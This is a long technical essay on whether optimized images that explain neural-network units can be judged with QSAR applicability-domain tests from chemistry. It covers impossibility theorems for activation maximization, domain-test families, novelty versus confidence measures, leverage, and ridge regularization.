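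There seems to be no direct rerun on newer networks, but Görgün and colleagues measured something related, which is how often a network assigns a visualization to the class it was optimized for. On ResNet-50 this happened for only 21.3% of images made with the wave-based method and 29.4% of those made with MACO. On ConvNeXt, a more recent design, the figures were 60.1% and 66.1%. In the remaining cases another class scored higher than the target, which suggests that the problem is not limited to Inception-V1. Their own method succeeded almost every time on both networks, but it matches activations to those of real images, so it too has a built-in advantage.

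The check assumes that a network processes related images along similar paths. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) offers some support for this in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The researchers identified the connections the network uses to recognize each class. Two breeds of corgi shared many more connections with each other than with revolvers, and revolvers shared the most with rifles. Even closely related classes shared only some of their connections, so a moderate mismatch is normal.

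A more direct approach is to remove part of the network and see what survives. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, did this for a different kind of optimized input. Their search picks out the parts of a photograph that restore the network's prediction fastest when added to a blank image. This test, called Insertion, is the reverse of Deletion. They first found the channels that supported the prediction on the intact photograph, by switching off one channel after another in a late layer until the probability of the class had halved. With the same channels off, they ran the Insertion test again and computed

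ρ = (score with the channels off) / (score with the channels on).

If the optimized result depends on the normal route to the prediction, ρ should be low. For the unconstrained search, ρ was 0.793 on one network and 0.822 on another, while established methods scored between 0.357 and 0.458. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed any score. Most of the unconstrained search's success therefore came from channels that the normal prediction did not need. In every network tested, the same search also produced the requested class from an all-black image for at least 92.8% of the targets.

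A constrained version of Zhang and McMillan's search passed one check but failed another. Its ρ on one network was 0.424, in line with the established methods, yet it still produced 95.2% of the requested classes from black images. On a vision transformer, where they masked patches instead of channels, ρ did not separate the unconstrained search from two established methods. Switching off channels can also put a network into a state that never occurs naturally, so the test has its own off-distribution problem.

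They did not test feature visualizations, but the method would be easy to apply to them. A researcher could find the channels that make the "golf ball" unit respond to photographs of golf balls, switch them off, and measure how much of the unit's response to the optimized image remains. Unlike the rank correlation, this test would give no weight to neurons that have no effect on the unit.

### What the extreme points of a function reveal

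The theorems in *Don't trust your eyes* apply to any method that explains a unit by the inputs that activate it most, including improved versions of today's methods, but not to methods that depart radically from activation maximization. Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function f that assigns an activation between 0 and 1 to every image x in the cube [0, 1]ᵈ, where d is the number of pixel values. They assume that the search works perfectly and returns the input x_max with the highest activation, the input x_min with the lowest, and the two activations f_max and f_min. The user may then apply any rule to predict f(x) for a new image.

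One simple rule is to ignore the images and always guess the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2. This guess is never wrong by more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. For neural networks in general, no rule can guarantee anything better. Whatever the rule, and whatever the function f, there is another function f′ with the same extreme points and values for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range somewhere in the cube. Knowing more about f helps only if the extra knowledge is very strong:

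| What the user knows about f | Can the user predict f(x) exactly? | Approximately? | Whether f(x) is nearer f_max or f_min? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a network that minimizes the average error on some data | No | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L | No | No | Only for small L |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No | No |
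| It is monotonic (always rising or always falling) | No | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with two or more inputs | No | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A pair of functions with a single input shows why the answer is so often no. Let x be the strength of a striped pattern, from 0 to 1, and compare

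f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and f₂(x) = min(1, 2x).

Both functions are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so the search can return the same result for both. (Each function is flat over half its range, but a slight tilt there would make the extreme points unique.) At x = 0.5, f₁ is still 0 but f₂ is already 1, so the first unit responds only to strong stripes, while the second responds fully to moderate ones. Any rule that predicts from the search result must make the same prediction for both, so at x = 0.5 it is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Both functions are simple enough for a network to compute each with a single hidden neuron.

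The row for linear functions with several inputs is consistent with the closed form for first-layer units, where the optimized input is the weight pattern itself, because the two cases allow the search to use different inputs. In a cube, a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner, which reveals only the sign of each weight. For example, 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1 and 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9 both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) they give 0.9 and 0.1. If the search ranges over all images up to a fixed norm, the maximizer points in the direction of the weights, and f_max and f_min determine the weights' size and the constant, so the user can predict every activation exactly. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a penalty in the search could have a similar effect.

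### Worst cases and ordinary cases

The theorems describe the worst case over the whole cube, and almost all of the cube is static that no user cares about. An explanation can be useful if it reduces the average error on natural inputs, even if it fails badly on some image of static. The theorems also prove that a troublesome f′ exists, but not that training would ever produce it. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They answer that their counterexamples are simple enough for training to find, but leave open how often that happens.

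The choice of task also matters. In the stripes example, a user who knows that the unit's response never falls as x rises can always say which of two inputs will activate it at least as much as the other. This user would do very well at ranking photographs, the usual test for people, even though the table has "No" in every column for monotonic functions. Average error also looks better than worst-case error. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, guessing f(x) = x is wrong by 0.25 on average for both functions, compared with 0.375 for always guessing 0.5. This advantage shrinks with many inputs, because a user who knows only that a function rises with each input cannot rank two images when each is higher than the other in some inputs.

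People do learn something from visualizations. In experiments by Judy Borowski and colleagues, participants who had seen a unit's visualizations did better than chance at picking which of two photographs activated it more strongly, although photographs were more helpful as explanations. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because for every unit that people read correctly there could be another with the same visualization that they would read wrongly. This is true of possible units, but visualizations can still be good evidence on average if people read most units in trained networks correctly. Only experiments on trained networks can establish whether they do.

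A domain test that confirms x_max lies among natural inputs does little to answer the theorems. If natural inputs in the striped example cover the whole interval from 0 to 1, both extreme points are inside the domain, but f₁ and f₂ still differ by the full output range at x = 0.5. An optimized input inside the domain shows how the unit responds to one natural input, as the most activating photograph in a dataset would. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their five or ten most activating inputs and still behave very differently near them.

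A limit on how fast the activation can change would help. In the same example, if the slope can never exceed 1.2, f(0.5) must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, but with a limit of 2 it can be anything from 0 to 1. Activations in image networks can usually change too fast for such a limit to be useful. In the earlier example of a colour image with 150,528 values, the activation changed at a rate of 0.001 for each value. If such an activation runs from 0 to 15, shifting every value by 0.05 could take it from its maximum to the midpoint. Two different photographs usually differ by far more than that, so the limit is informative only for near-copies of the optimized image.

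Some units may still be simple enough for their extreme points to be informative. Geirhos and colleagues looked for a sign of this in 84 units of Inception-V1 whose interpretability to people other researchers had already measured. They started the search from photographs that strongly activated each unit and recorded how sharply its direction turned. Units whose searches turned less in the first steps tended to be easier for people to interpret (a correlation of −0.36 between turning and interpretability). Interpretability was unrelated to how far the whole search path was from a straight line (0.02), and the researchers describe their evidence as very preliminary.

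## What an applicability domain is, and what changes when it is applied to explanations

In March 2002, experts from industry, universities and government met in Setúbal, Portugal, to agree on when regulators could rely on a QSAR prediction. They defined a model's applicability domain as the physicochemical, structural or biological space that its training set covers and in which it can make predictions for new compounds. Ideally, modellers would describe this space with the model's own descriptors and use the model only to interpolate within it.

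The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) built on this work in its *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (QSAR models, 2004). Under these principles, a model should have a defined endpoint (the property it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, measures of its fit and predictive power, and a mechanistic interpretation if possible. According to a note to the principles, QSAR models are simplifications, so each works only for certain structures, properties and mechanisms of action.

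The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) keeps a definition from the organization's 2007 guidance, which describes the domain as the space where the model "makes predictions with a given reliability". This definition concerns the size of the errors, whereas the Setúbal definition concerns where the training data lie. In practice, chemists often measure where the data lie and assume that errors are small nearby, but that assumption can fail. In the fish-toxicity example, the pesticide's log P could be well within the alcohols' range and the prediction would still be worthless.

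The OECD does not prescribe a method for defining the domain, and practice varies. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models to Predict Thyroid Hormone* (Evangelista and Papa, 2025) covers 86 models published between 2010 and 2024, 32 of which had no explicit domain. Schultz and colleagues point out that there is also no unique ground truth about which cases belong inside a domain.

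### Four families of test

In 2005 Joanna Jaworska, Nina Nikolova-Jeliazkova and Tom Aldenberg reviewed the available methods for defining an applicability domain and sorted them into four families, based on ranges, geometry, distance and probability density. They also proposed including the model's response in the description of the training data, so that an unusually high or low output would be evidence that a query is outside the domain. Activation maximization searches for inputs that produce an unusually high output, so this check would reject many optimized inputs just because the search succeeded.

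The families make different assumptions about the shape of the data. Suppose a training set contains two clusters, one of light molecules with a low log P and one of heavy molecules with a high log P, with nothing in between.

Range methods accept any molecule whose descriptors all lie between the lowest and highest training values. They would accept a heavy molecule with a low log P, although no training compound resembles it. Rotating the axes to follow the main directions of spread in the data (principal component analysis, or PCA) excludes that molecule, but the accepted region still includes the gap between the clusters.

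The usual geometric method is the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around the training points. It too excludes the heavy molecule with a low log P and includes the gap. It becomes hard to compute as the number of descriptors grows.

Distance methods measure how far a molecule lies from the centre of the training data or from its nearest neighbours there. When the training data form two clusters, the centre falls in the gap between them, so a test based on distance from the centre rates an empty region as the safest, a problem that a nearest-neighbour test avoids. Leverage is a distance method because it depends on distance from the centre, scaled by the data's spread.

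Density methods estimate how common molecules are at each point, for example by placing a smooth bump on every training compound and adding up the bumps. They can detect the gap and follow irregular shapes, but the result depends on the width of the bumps.

Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, tried all four families on two models of the bioconcentration factor, which measures how much more concentrated a chemical becomes in a fish than in the surrounding water. The models were small neural networks with five descriptors each and 378 training compounds. One test set held 95 compounds chosen at random from the same collection as the training set, and the other held 108 compounds from a different collection. For each method, the researchers subtracted the typical error (root mean square) on accepted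 compounds from the error on rejected ones. A positive difference means that the model predicted the rejected compounds worse, as a domain test should ensure. The models predict logarithms, so an error of 1 corresponds to a factor of ten. These are the results for one of the models:

| Method | Rejected, same collection (of 95) | Error difference | Rejected, different collection (of 108) | Error difference |
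|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of each descriptor | 0 | – | 2 | 1.80 |
| Range after rotating the axes | 2 | 0.37 | 3 | 1.53 |
| Convex hull | 22 | −0.05 | 31 | 0.37 |
| Distance from the centre (Euclidean) | 7 | 0.15 | 12 | 0.75 |
| Distance from the centre (Mahalanobis, scaled by spread) | 6 | −0.17 | 5 | 0.16 |
| Distance to the five nearest neighbours (city-block) | 7 | 0.03 | 11 | 0.94 |
| Density | 29 | 0.16 | 46 | 0.37 |

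The tests did better on the different collection, where more of the compounds were unlike the training data. On the same collection, most differences were small and two were negative. The density method rejected 43% of the different collection, which leaves a user with far fewer predictions. The largest differences come from only two or three compounds, so they are weak evidence about the methods in general. In both test sets, the second model predicted the compounds rejected by the Mahalanobis test better than the accepted ones.

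The choice of cut-off mattered as much as the choice of method. With Euclidean distance from the centre, between 1 and 36 compounds from the different collection were rejected, depending on the rule that set the cut-off. Sahigara and colleagues chose the distance that 95% of training compounds fall within, partly because it gave good results on these same test sets, so the table may make the distance methods look better than they are. For two other nearest-neighbour versions, some of the published error differences are inconsistent with the accuracy figures beside them. Sahigara and colleagues concluded that no method suits every case and advised comparing the results of several.

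### Applicability, reliability and decidability

Thierry Hanser and his colleagues argued in 2016 that the term "applicability domain" mixes several questions. Hanser (2018), in *Applicability Domain*, illustrates the problem with a model that is 83% accurate. This figure describes the model's accuracy across a million compounds in a screening programme, but a safety assessor with a single compound needs to know how reliable that one prediction is.

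Hanser separates three questions. *Applicability* is whether the model can be used for a given compound. If the training set contained no boronic acids, the model could not have learned their effect, so it is not applicable to a new one even if that compound's weight and log P are ordinary. *Reliability* is whether the prediction is good enough for the intended use. A chemist judges this by how close the nearest training compounds are, how good their measurements were and how well the model predicted them. *Decidability* is whether the evidence leads to a clear conclusion. If half of a compound's neighbours are toxic and half are not, the model may be applicable and reliable in that region but still give no clear answer.

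The OECD's framework also assesses the domain and reliability separately, because a valid model can still make unacceptable predictions. Before accepting a prediction, an assessor checks that the input is correct, the substance is within the domain, the prediction is reliable and the outcome suits the regulatory purpose.

Hanser's questions can be adapted to an optimized image, although no experiment seems to have tried this. Applicability would depend on whether the image resembles the inputs the network was trained to handle. Reliability would depend on how well similar images had explained other units, which requires a record of experiments in which people used visualizations to predict responses to photographs. Decidability would depend on whether images from several random starts suggest the same concept. Most of the chemists' tests address applicability and part of reliability. The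 altered networks of Geirhos and colleagues show that decidability is not enough, because one unit's optimized image is a clear picture of a donut although the unit responds to feathers.

### Model error and viewer error

In QSAR, the risk is that the model predicts a molecule's property incorrectly. If f(x) is the predicted property of molecule x and y(x) is the true value, the *model error* is |f(x) − y(x)|. The chemist doesn't know y(x), so a domain test estimates indirectly whether the error is likely to be large.

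An optimized input x* involves no comparable unknown, because running the network gives the unit's activation a(x*) exactly, whether x* is a photograph or static. The risk is that a viewer will draw a false conclusion about other inputs. Let g(x) be the activation that a viewer expects for a natural input x after seeing x*. The *viewer error*, called E₁ earlier, is the average of |g(x) − a(x)| over natural inputs.

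A QSAR domain test examines the molecule for which the model's prediction may be wrong. A domain test on an optimized image would examine that image, x*, but the viewer makes mistakes about new photographs, which may all lie inside the domain. The test would therefore assess the viewer's evidence rather than the cases to which the viewer applies it.

QSAR tests also depend on the model having been fitted to known values. Fitting usually makes the model's error small near the training compounds, and chemists can measure how the error grows with distance from them. But training a neural network never specifies the correct activation of a hidden unit for a particular photograph, so there is no error on the training data from which to extrapolate.

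Viewer error may not rise steadily with distance from the data, even if model error does. An optimized input far outside the data can help a viewer identify the right property, while a realistic picture of a cow on grass can mislead a viewer about a unit that responds only to grass.

Validating a cut-off against a model's errors therefore doesn't show that it also predicts viewers' errors. In an invented example, an engineer finds that a classifier mislabels 5% of the photographs within a distance of 10 from the training data and 40% of those farther away, and sets the cut-off at 10. One optimized image for a "golf ball" unit lies at a distance of 30 and shows only dimples. After seeing it, people can pick the more strongly activating of two photographs 70% of the time. Another image lies at a distance of 8 and shows a ball on a lawn. People who have seen it look for grass and are right only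 50% of the time. The cut-off works for its original purpose, but it rejects the useful image and accepts the useless one. Measuring the real relationship between distance and usefulness would require optimized images for many units, with a domain score for each image and a test of how much it helps people predict the unit's activation.

The chemists' own rules call for that kind of fresh validation. Under the OECD's framework, the assessment of a model is specific to a regulatory purpose, and assessors should repeat it for a new one. Moving from predicting a molecule's toxicity to explaining a neuron is a much larger change of purpose than the framework was written for. Recent work in chemistry also treats prediction and explanation as separate tasks. In *Explainable random forest predictions of polyester biodegradability using high-throughput biodegradation data*, Jacob, Parker and colleagues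 (2025) used a domain check to make their predictions more reliable and a separate attribution method to find which structural features mattered.

Some optimized inputs do carry a risk of model error, though. For example, a chemist might ask for the smallest change to a toxic molecule that would make the model predict that it is harmless. The answer is both a counterfactual explanation of the model and a prediction about a substance that someone could make and test, so a QSAR domain test applies directly.

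The same is true when a network stands in for a brain, because its prediction for an optimized image may differ from the real response. Walker and colleagues could compare the two in their mice, but Bladon and Bent had no scan of a person looking at their optimized image, so the predicted fourfold response could be a large model error. A domain test could warn of such errors, but finding out whether the image helps a person understand the neurons would require a separate test.

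### Novelty measures and confidence measures

Distance from the training data is often a poor guide even to model error. In *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models* (2017), Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues compared two kinds of measure on ten datasets with six types of classifier, including random forests (collections of decision trees) and small neural networks. A *novelty measure* scores how unusual a compound is from its descriptors alone, for example by its distance to the five nearest training compounds. A *confidence measure* uses the classifier itself and typically reflects how far the compound lies from the boundary between the classes. A common example is the probability that the classifier assigns to its predicted class.

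To compare them, the researchers ranked the compounds from the surest predictions of one class, through the doubtful ones, to the surest predictions of the other class. They scored each ranking by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random member of the first class ranks above a random member of the second. Normally 0.5 is chance, but here the classifier's predictions had already separated most of the compounds. If the measure itself carried no information, the score would be

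AUC_random = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2,

where sensitivity and specificity are the shares of the two classes that the classifier labels correctly. The highest possible score is 1 − (1 − sensitivity)(1 − specificity).

On a dataset of 6,512 compounds tested for whether they cause mutations in bacteria, a random forest had a sensitivity of 0.823 and a specificity of 0.770. An uninformative measure would score 0.797 and a perfect one 0.959. The class probability scored 0.87, about 45% of the possible improvement, and the best novelty measure scored 0.81, about 8%. On an easier dataset of compounds that may inhibit a blood-clotting enzyme, an uninformative measure would already score 0.954, so the scores of 0.98 for the class probability and 0.97 for the best novelty measure are less impressive than they look.

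No novelty measure had a higher AUC than the classifier's class probability on any dataset, although some tied after rounding. With random forests, the class probability ranked compounds significantly better than chance on all ten datasets, while the novelty measures did so on five at most, and some on none. The AUC gap between the best and worst measures was modest, between 0.02 and 0.14 for a given classifier and dataset, and was largest when the classification task was of intermediate difficulty.

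Klingspohn and colleagues explain that an unusual compound can be isolated for two reasons. It may lie near a class boundary that is poorly placed because there were few training examples there, or it may lie far from the boundary on the correct side, where classification is easy. Novelty measures ignore the classes, so they cannot distinguish these cases. The datasets also had up to 1,522 descriptors, and distances and densities are hard to estimate in so many dimensions.

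The study may understate the value of novelty measures for inputs that are very unlike the training data. Its test compounds came from the same datasets as the training compounds, so few can have been very different from them. In the comparison by Sahigara and colleagues, domain tests generally helped more with compounds from a different collection. Optimized images can be even less like the training data. Klingspohn and colleagues also did not test deep networks.

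Maximizing a class output inflates the quantity that confidence measures depend on, so these measures are a poor way to judge the optimized inputs. The search moves away from the decision boundary, and confidence measures rate inputs farther from the boundary as safer. Judged by confidence, the static that Nguyen and colleagues evolved would rank among the most trustworthy inputs. Inputs optimized for a hidden neuron pose a different problem, because the neuron does not predict a class and so has no class probability to measure.

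Agreement among separately trained models is harder to inflate by accident. Klingspohn and colleagues tested a version of this measure, the spread of predictions within an ensemble, which did slightly worse than class probabilities but better than the novelty measures. If the search uses only one network, a second network may not agree with the result, and the two AlexNets in the study by Nguyen and colleagues agreed only in part. Using a second network as a control tests whether an effect carries over, but not whether the image would help a viewer.

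### The choice of representation

A domain test converts an input x, such as a molecule or an image, to a vector φ(x), its representation, and then calculates a score T(φ(x)) from that vector alone. Two inputs with the same representation get the same score, however different they are in other ways. For example, the two forms of carvone are mirror images with the same molecular weight and log P, but one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. A domain test that used only those two descriptors would give them the same score.

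The Setúbal definition suggests using the model's own descriptors, which is a natural choice for QSAR. The model receives only these numbers, so a property they leave out cannot change the prediction, though it may change the true value. For an image network, the equivalent numbers are the pixels, but there are other options, and none is right for every purpose. One is to use the activations of one of the network's layers, and another is to use the output of a separate encoder, a network trained to turn images into vectors.

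Pixels preserve everything in the image, but distances between them correspond poorly to what people see or what a network uses. In the earlier image of 150,528 values, the barely visible shift of 0.01 per value that raised the activation moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. If moving the whole photograph sideways by one pixel changes each value by about 0.05, that harmless change moves the image about 19, five times as far. A range test on pixels is even worse, because in a large enough training set almost every pixel will be black in some photographs and white in others. The test will therefore accept almost any image with legal pixel values, including static.

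The activations of a layer are closer to what the network uses, but many different images can produce nearly the same ones. If a layer has 2,048 activations, then at a typical image there are at least 148,480 independent directions in which a small enough change to the pixels leaves all the activations almost unchanged. In 2015 Sara Sabour and her colleagues used this kind of freedom to make barely visible changes to a photograph that brought its activations in a chosen layer close to those of a quite different photograph. The altered image's activations also seemed typical of natural images.

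Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and his colleagues produced a more extreme version in 2018 with a network that can run backwards from its outputs to an image. They took the outputs that determine the class from one photograph and the remaining outputs, which the classifier ignores, from another, then ran the network backwards on the combination. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had the class scores of the first. A domain test based on those scores would give the same result for this image as for the first photograph.

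The activations remain an accurate description of what happens inside the network despite such a collision, because if two images produce identical activations in a layer, every unit that depends only on that layer responds to them identically. But an explanation also depends on what the viewer sees. A test on a layer's activations can confirm that an optimized image produces activations like those of real golf balls, but not that the image shows what real golf balls have in common.

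A separate encoder provides a partly independent view. It may place a patch of static far from any photograph even if the static produces ordinary activations in the network under study. But it also discards information, so an encoder trained to recognize objects may miss a faint pattern that strongly affects the unit, such as the invisible one that identified cats and dogs in the earlier example. The encoder's training data determine which inputs count as unusual, and it may share some of the first network's faults.

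Suppose someone alters a training photograph of a car, almost invisibly, so that its activations in one layer match those of a golf ball. The altered image is very close to the original photograph in pixels, close to photographs of golf balls in that layer, and close to photographs of cars in a separate encoder that the alteration doesn't affect. All three representations place the image inside the domain, but a viewer who takes it as an explanation of the "golf ball" unit will think the unit detects cars. A test that reports only the distance to the nearest training image misses this problem, because it leaves out that the nearest neighbours are golf balls in one representation and cars in the other two.

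## Leverage as a domain test

Leverage comes from linear regression, where it measures how uncertain a prediction is because of the query's position relative to the training data. Suppose a chemist has n molecules with p descriptors each. She writes each molecule as a vector x that begins with a 1, which stands for the model's constant term (the intercept), and stacks these vectors as the rows of a matrix X. She assumes that the measured values are y = Xβ + ε, where β holds the true coefficients and the errors ε are independent with the same variance σ². Least squares estimates the coefficients as β̂ = (X′X)⁻¹X′y and predicts x′β̂ for a new molecule. This prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements, so its variance is

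Var(x′β̂) = σ² x′(X′X)⁻¹X′X(X′X)⁻¹x = σ² x′(X′X)⁻¹x.

The factor h(x) = x′(X′X)⁻¹x is the leverage. It does not depend on the measured values, so the chemist can calculate it for any molecule from descriptors alone. If h(x) is 0.25 and the chemist repeated all the measurements and refitted the model many times, the standard deviation of the predictions for x would be half that of the error in a single measurement.

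### Mahalanobis distance and the cut-off

Leverage is closely related to the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of the data relative to the data's spread in that direction. If z is the molecule's descriptor vector without the leading 1, μ the average of the training vectors and S their covariance matrix (with n in the denominator), then

D² = (z − μ)′S⁻¹(z − μ) and h(x) = (1 + D²)/n.

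The two measures therefore always rank molecules in the same order. The covariance matrix also accounts for correlations between descriptors. Sahigara and colleagues point out that Euclidean and city-block distances do this only if the chemist first rotates the axes.

Suppose 100 training molecules have two descriptors, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points form a narrow diagonal band, with a variance of 1.9 along the band and 0.1 across it. The molecules (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2.83 from the centre. For (2, 2), along the band, D² is 8/1.9, or about 4.2, and the leverage is about 0.05. For (2, −2), across the band, D² is 8/0.1 = 80 and the leverage is 0.81. Both descriptors of (2, −2) are within the ordinary range, but almost no training molecule combines a high value of one with a low value of the other.

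The leverages of the training molecules add up to p + 1, so their average is (p + 1)/n. The usual cut-off is three times this average, h* = 3(p + 1)/n. In the example, h* is 0.09, so the test accepts (2, 2) and rejects (2, −2). The multiplier of 3 is a convention. *Computer-Aided Strategy on 5-(Substituted benzylidene) Thiazolidine-2,4-Diones*, a search for diabetes drugs, uses 2.5.

The cut-off becomes much less strict as the number of descriptors, p, increases. In terms of distance, the test rejects a molecule when D² exceeds 3p + 2. If the descriptors follow a normal distribution, D² averages p with a standard deviation of about √(2p). With two descriptors, the test rejects about 1.8% of ordinary molecules. With 2,048, a common size for the last hidden layer of an image network, the cut-off lies about 64 standard deviations above the average, so the test would practically never reject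 an ordinary input and would also miss many unusual ones. A researcher who applies leverage to a network should therefore set the cut-off from the leverages of natural images not used to calculate the matrix.

Hou, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption*, applied the usual cut-off to models of how strongly chemicals bind a protein that carries thyroid hormone. With 25 descriptors and 1,001 training compounds, the cut-off was 0.08, and 97.5% of the test compounds and 96.0% of the validation compounds fell below it. They warn that all these compounds came from one chemical inventory, so the high percentages mostly reflect similarity within it. If the descriptors were normally distributed, the cut-off should have rejected only a few compounds in a million, so rejecting 4% of the validation compounds suggests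 the data have much heavier tails. Their best model was a collection of decision trees, for which σ²h(x) is not the variance of the prediction, so leverage measures only how unusual a compound is.

### The Williams plot

Chemists often display leverage in a *Williams plot*, with leverage on the horizontal axis and the standardized residual (the model's error divided by its typical size) on the vertical axis. A vertical line marks h*, and horizontal lines mark the largest acceptable residual, which Hou and colleagues set at 2 and some other studies set at 3. A compound to the right of h* with a small residual is unusual but well predicted. The plot also shows errors that leverage alone would miss, because a compound that looks ordinary, to the left of h*, can still have a large residual.

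The vertical axis shows the residual, which requires a measured value. *Explainable Multi-Isoform QSAR, PubChem Concordance, and Applicability-Domain-Guided Prioritization* (Elsayad and Elsayad, 2026) plots 20 untested drug candidates at a residual of zero, only to show their leverage. An image optimized for a hidden unit has no residual either, because it involves no model error. The closest substitute would be the viewer error, which a researcher could plot against leverage for many optimized images.

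### Leverage on a layer's activations

The simplest way to apply leverage to a network is to replace the descriptors with the activations of one layer. If f is the vector of activations for a new image and the rows of F are the activations for the training images, the leverage is h = f′(F′F)⁻¹f. (This version has no intercept, so it measures distance from zero activation instead of from the average. Adding a constant 1 to every vector restores the intercept.)

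Bigi, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *A prediction rigidity formalism for low-cost uncertainties in trained neural networks*, derive this formula by asking how much worse a network would fit its training data if someone forced it to give a different answer for one query. Let g be the gradient of the network's prediction with respect to its weights (not the pixels), and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Moving the prediction by an amount δ raises the loss by about

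δ² / (2 g′H⁻¹g).

If g′H⁻¹g is large, the answer can change with little increase in the training loss, so the training data hardly constrain it. When the network's output is a weighted sum of the activations f and only those weights can change, g equals f. For a squared-error loss, H is then proportional to F′F, and the formula reduces to leverage.

The derivation assumes that the final readout is linear and that the earlier layers contribute no uncertainty. *Prediction rigidities for data-driven chemistry* (2024) states the same condition on the readout. Bigi and colleagues justify ignoring the earlier layers with a theory of very wide networks, and they expect the estimate to be better when the last layer is wide. In one test, they trained a network to predict California house prices using houses far from the ocean, then applied it to houses near the ocean. The estimated errors were noticeably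 higher for the coastal houses and matched the actual errors well. This is good evidence that leverage can detect model error outside the training domain, but the coastal houses were not chosen to maximize the network's output.

### Leverage on gradients

Another approach keeps all the weights and uses their gradients. It rests on the *Laplace approximation*, which David MacKay applied to neural networks in the early 1990s. This approximation treats the trained weights w₀ as the centre of a normal distribution of plausible weights, with covariance α²H⁻¹, where α² is a constant that researchers calibrate on separate data. The *linearized* version also approximates the network as a linear function of its weights near w₀:

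output(x; w) ≈ output(x; w₀) + g(x)′(w − w₀).

The variance of the output is then α² g(x)′H⁻¹g(x). For an ordinary linear regression, g(x) is x, so this is leverage again. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025) show in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* that linear regression, Gaussian processes and neural networks all have a formula of this form, which they interpret in each case as a squared Mahalanobis distance.

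The gradient version makes stronger assumptions about the weights. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) lists normally distributed noise in the measured values and independent normal distributions for the weights before training. The approximation can be poor if the plausible weights are not roughly normally distributed around the trained ones, or if the network is far from linear in its weights over that range. *laplax* (2025), a software library, can avoid the linear approximation by drawing many sets of weights and running the network with each. The matrix can also be too large, with 625 trillion entries for a network with 25 million weights, so researchers approximate it or restrict it to some of the weights.

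A hidden unit has no correct activation, so neither version estimates an error for it. A researcher can still compare the unit's gradient on the optimized image with its gradients on training images, but this shows only how unusual the image is for that unit.

### Near-singular matrices

The formula requires the inverse of X′X, which does not exist if there are more descriptors than training examples, if a neuron outputs zero on every training image, or if one descriptor is an exact combination of others, as when a molecule's weight is listed in both grams and ounces. Strongly correlated descriptors cause nearly the same problem, according to the documentation for *LeverageADChecker*, a scikit-fingerprints tool that calculates leverage for molecules. Hou and colleagues removed descriptors that had a correlation above 0.95 with an earlier one.

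With a network's activations, the usual remedy is to add a small constant ς², called a *ridge*, to the diagonal of the matrix:

h(x) = x′(X′X + ς²I)⁻¹x.

Without a ridge, each principal direction of the data contributes to the leverage the squared distance along it divided by the total squared spread of the training data in that direction. The ridge adds ς² to that spread, which limits the contribution of directions in which the training data hardly vary. In the example of 100 molecules, the total squared spread is 190 along the band and 10 across it. With a ridge of 10 that does not penalize the intercept, the leverage of (2, −2) falls from 0.81 to 0.41. With a ridge of 100 it falls to 0.083, below the cut-off of 0.09. But the ridge also lowers the average leverage of the training molecules. A cut-off at three times the new average would be about 0.05, and the molecule would again exceed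 it.

Grasselli and colleagues report that, in numerical experiments, changing the ridge by several orders of magnitude hardly affects the estimated uncertainty. That may not hold for optimized inputs, because the ridge has the most influence in directions where natural images hardly vary, and a search can move the activations in those directions. Using a pseudoinverse instead of the inverse would be worse, because it ignores directions without any training variation. An image that strongly activated a neuron inactive on all training images would then receive no penalty for it.

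*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) scores an input only by the part of its gradient that lies outside the span of the training gradients. The gradient version of leverage, after rescaling, approaches this score as its ridge shrinks towards zero. The score is zero for any input whose gradient is a linear combination of training gradients, however extreme the combination.

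### Why strong activation raises leverage

Activation maximization affects leverage directly if the unit is a linear readout of the layer, as a class score is of the last hidden layer. Let the unit's activation be a = w′f, leaving out any constant. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(w′f)² ≤ (w′F′Fw)(f′(F′F)⁻¹f).

The first factor on the right is the sum of the squared activations over the n training images, which equals n times the square of their root mean square (RMS). The second factor is the leverage. If k is the optimized image's activation divided by the RMS, then

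h ≥ k²/n.

A strong activation alone therefore raises the minimum possible leverage. The same bound applies to the gradient version if the researcher builds the matrix from the unit's own gradients and the unit is either linear or a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The bound still holds because multiplying the gradient for the unit's incoming weights and constant by their values gives back the activation.

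The bound forces a rejection only if k² exceeds 3(p + 1), regardless of the number of training images, so it rarely decides the result in a large layer. The threshold for k is 3 with two dimensions but about 78 with 2,048. The leverage equals k²/n if and only if f is proportional to F′Fw, a pattern that raises the unit's activation mostly through directions in which the training activations are large. With k = 10, such a pattern would have a leverage of 100/n, about a twentieth of the average for the training images (2,048/n). There may be no image that produces exactly this pattern, but the calculation shows that strong activation alone does not imply high leverage.

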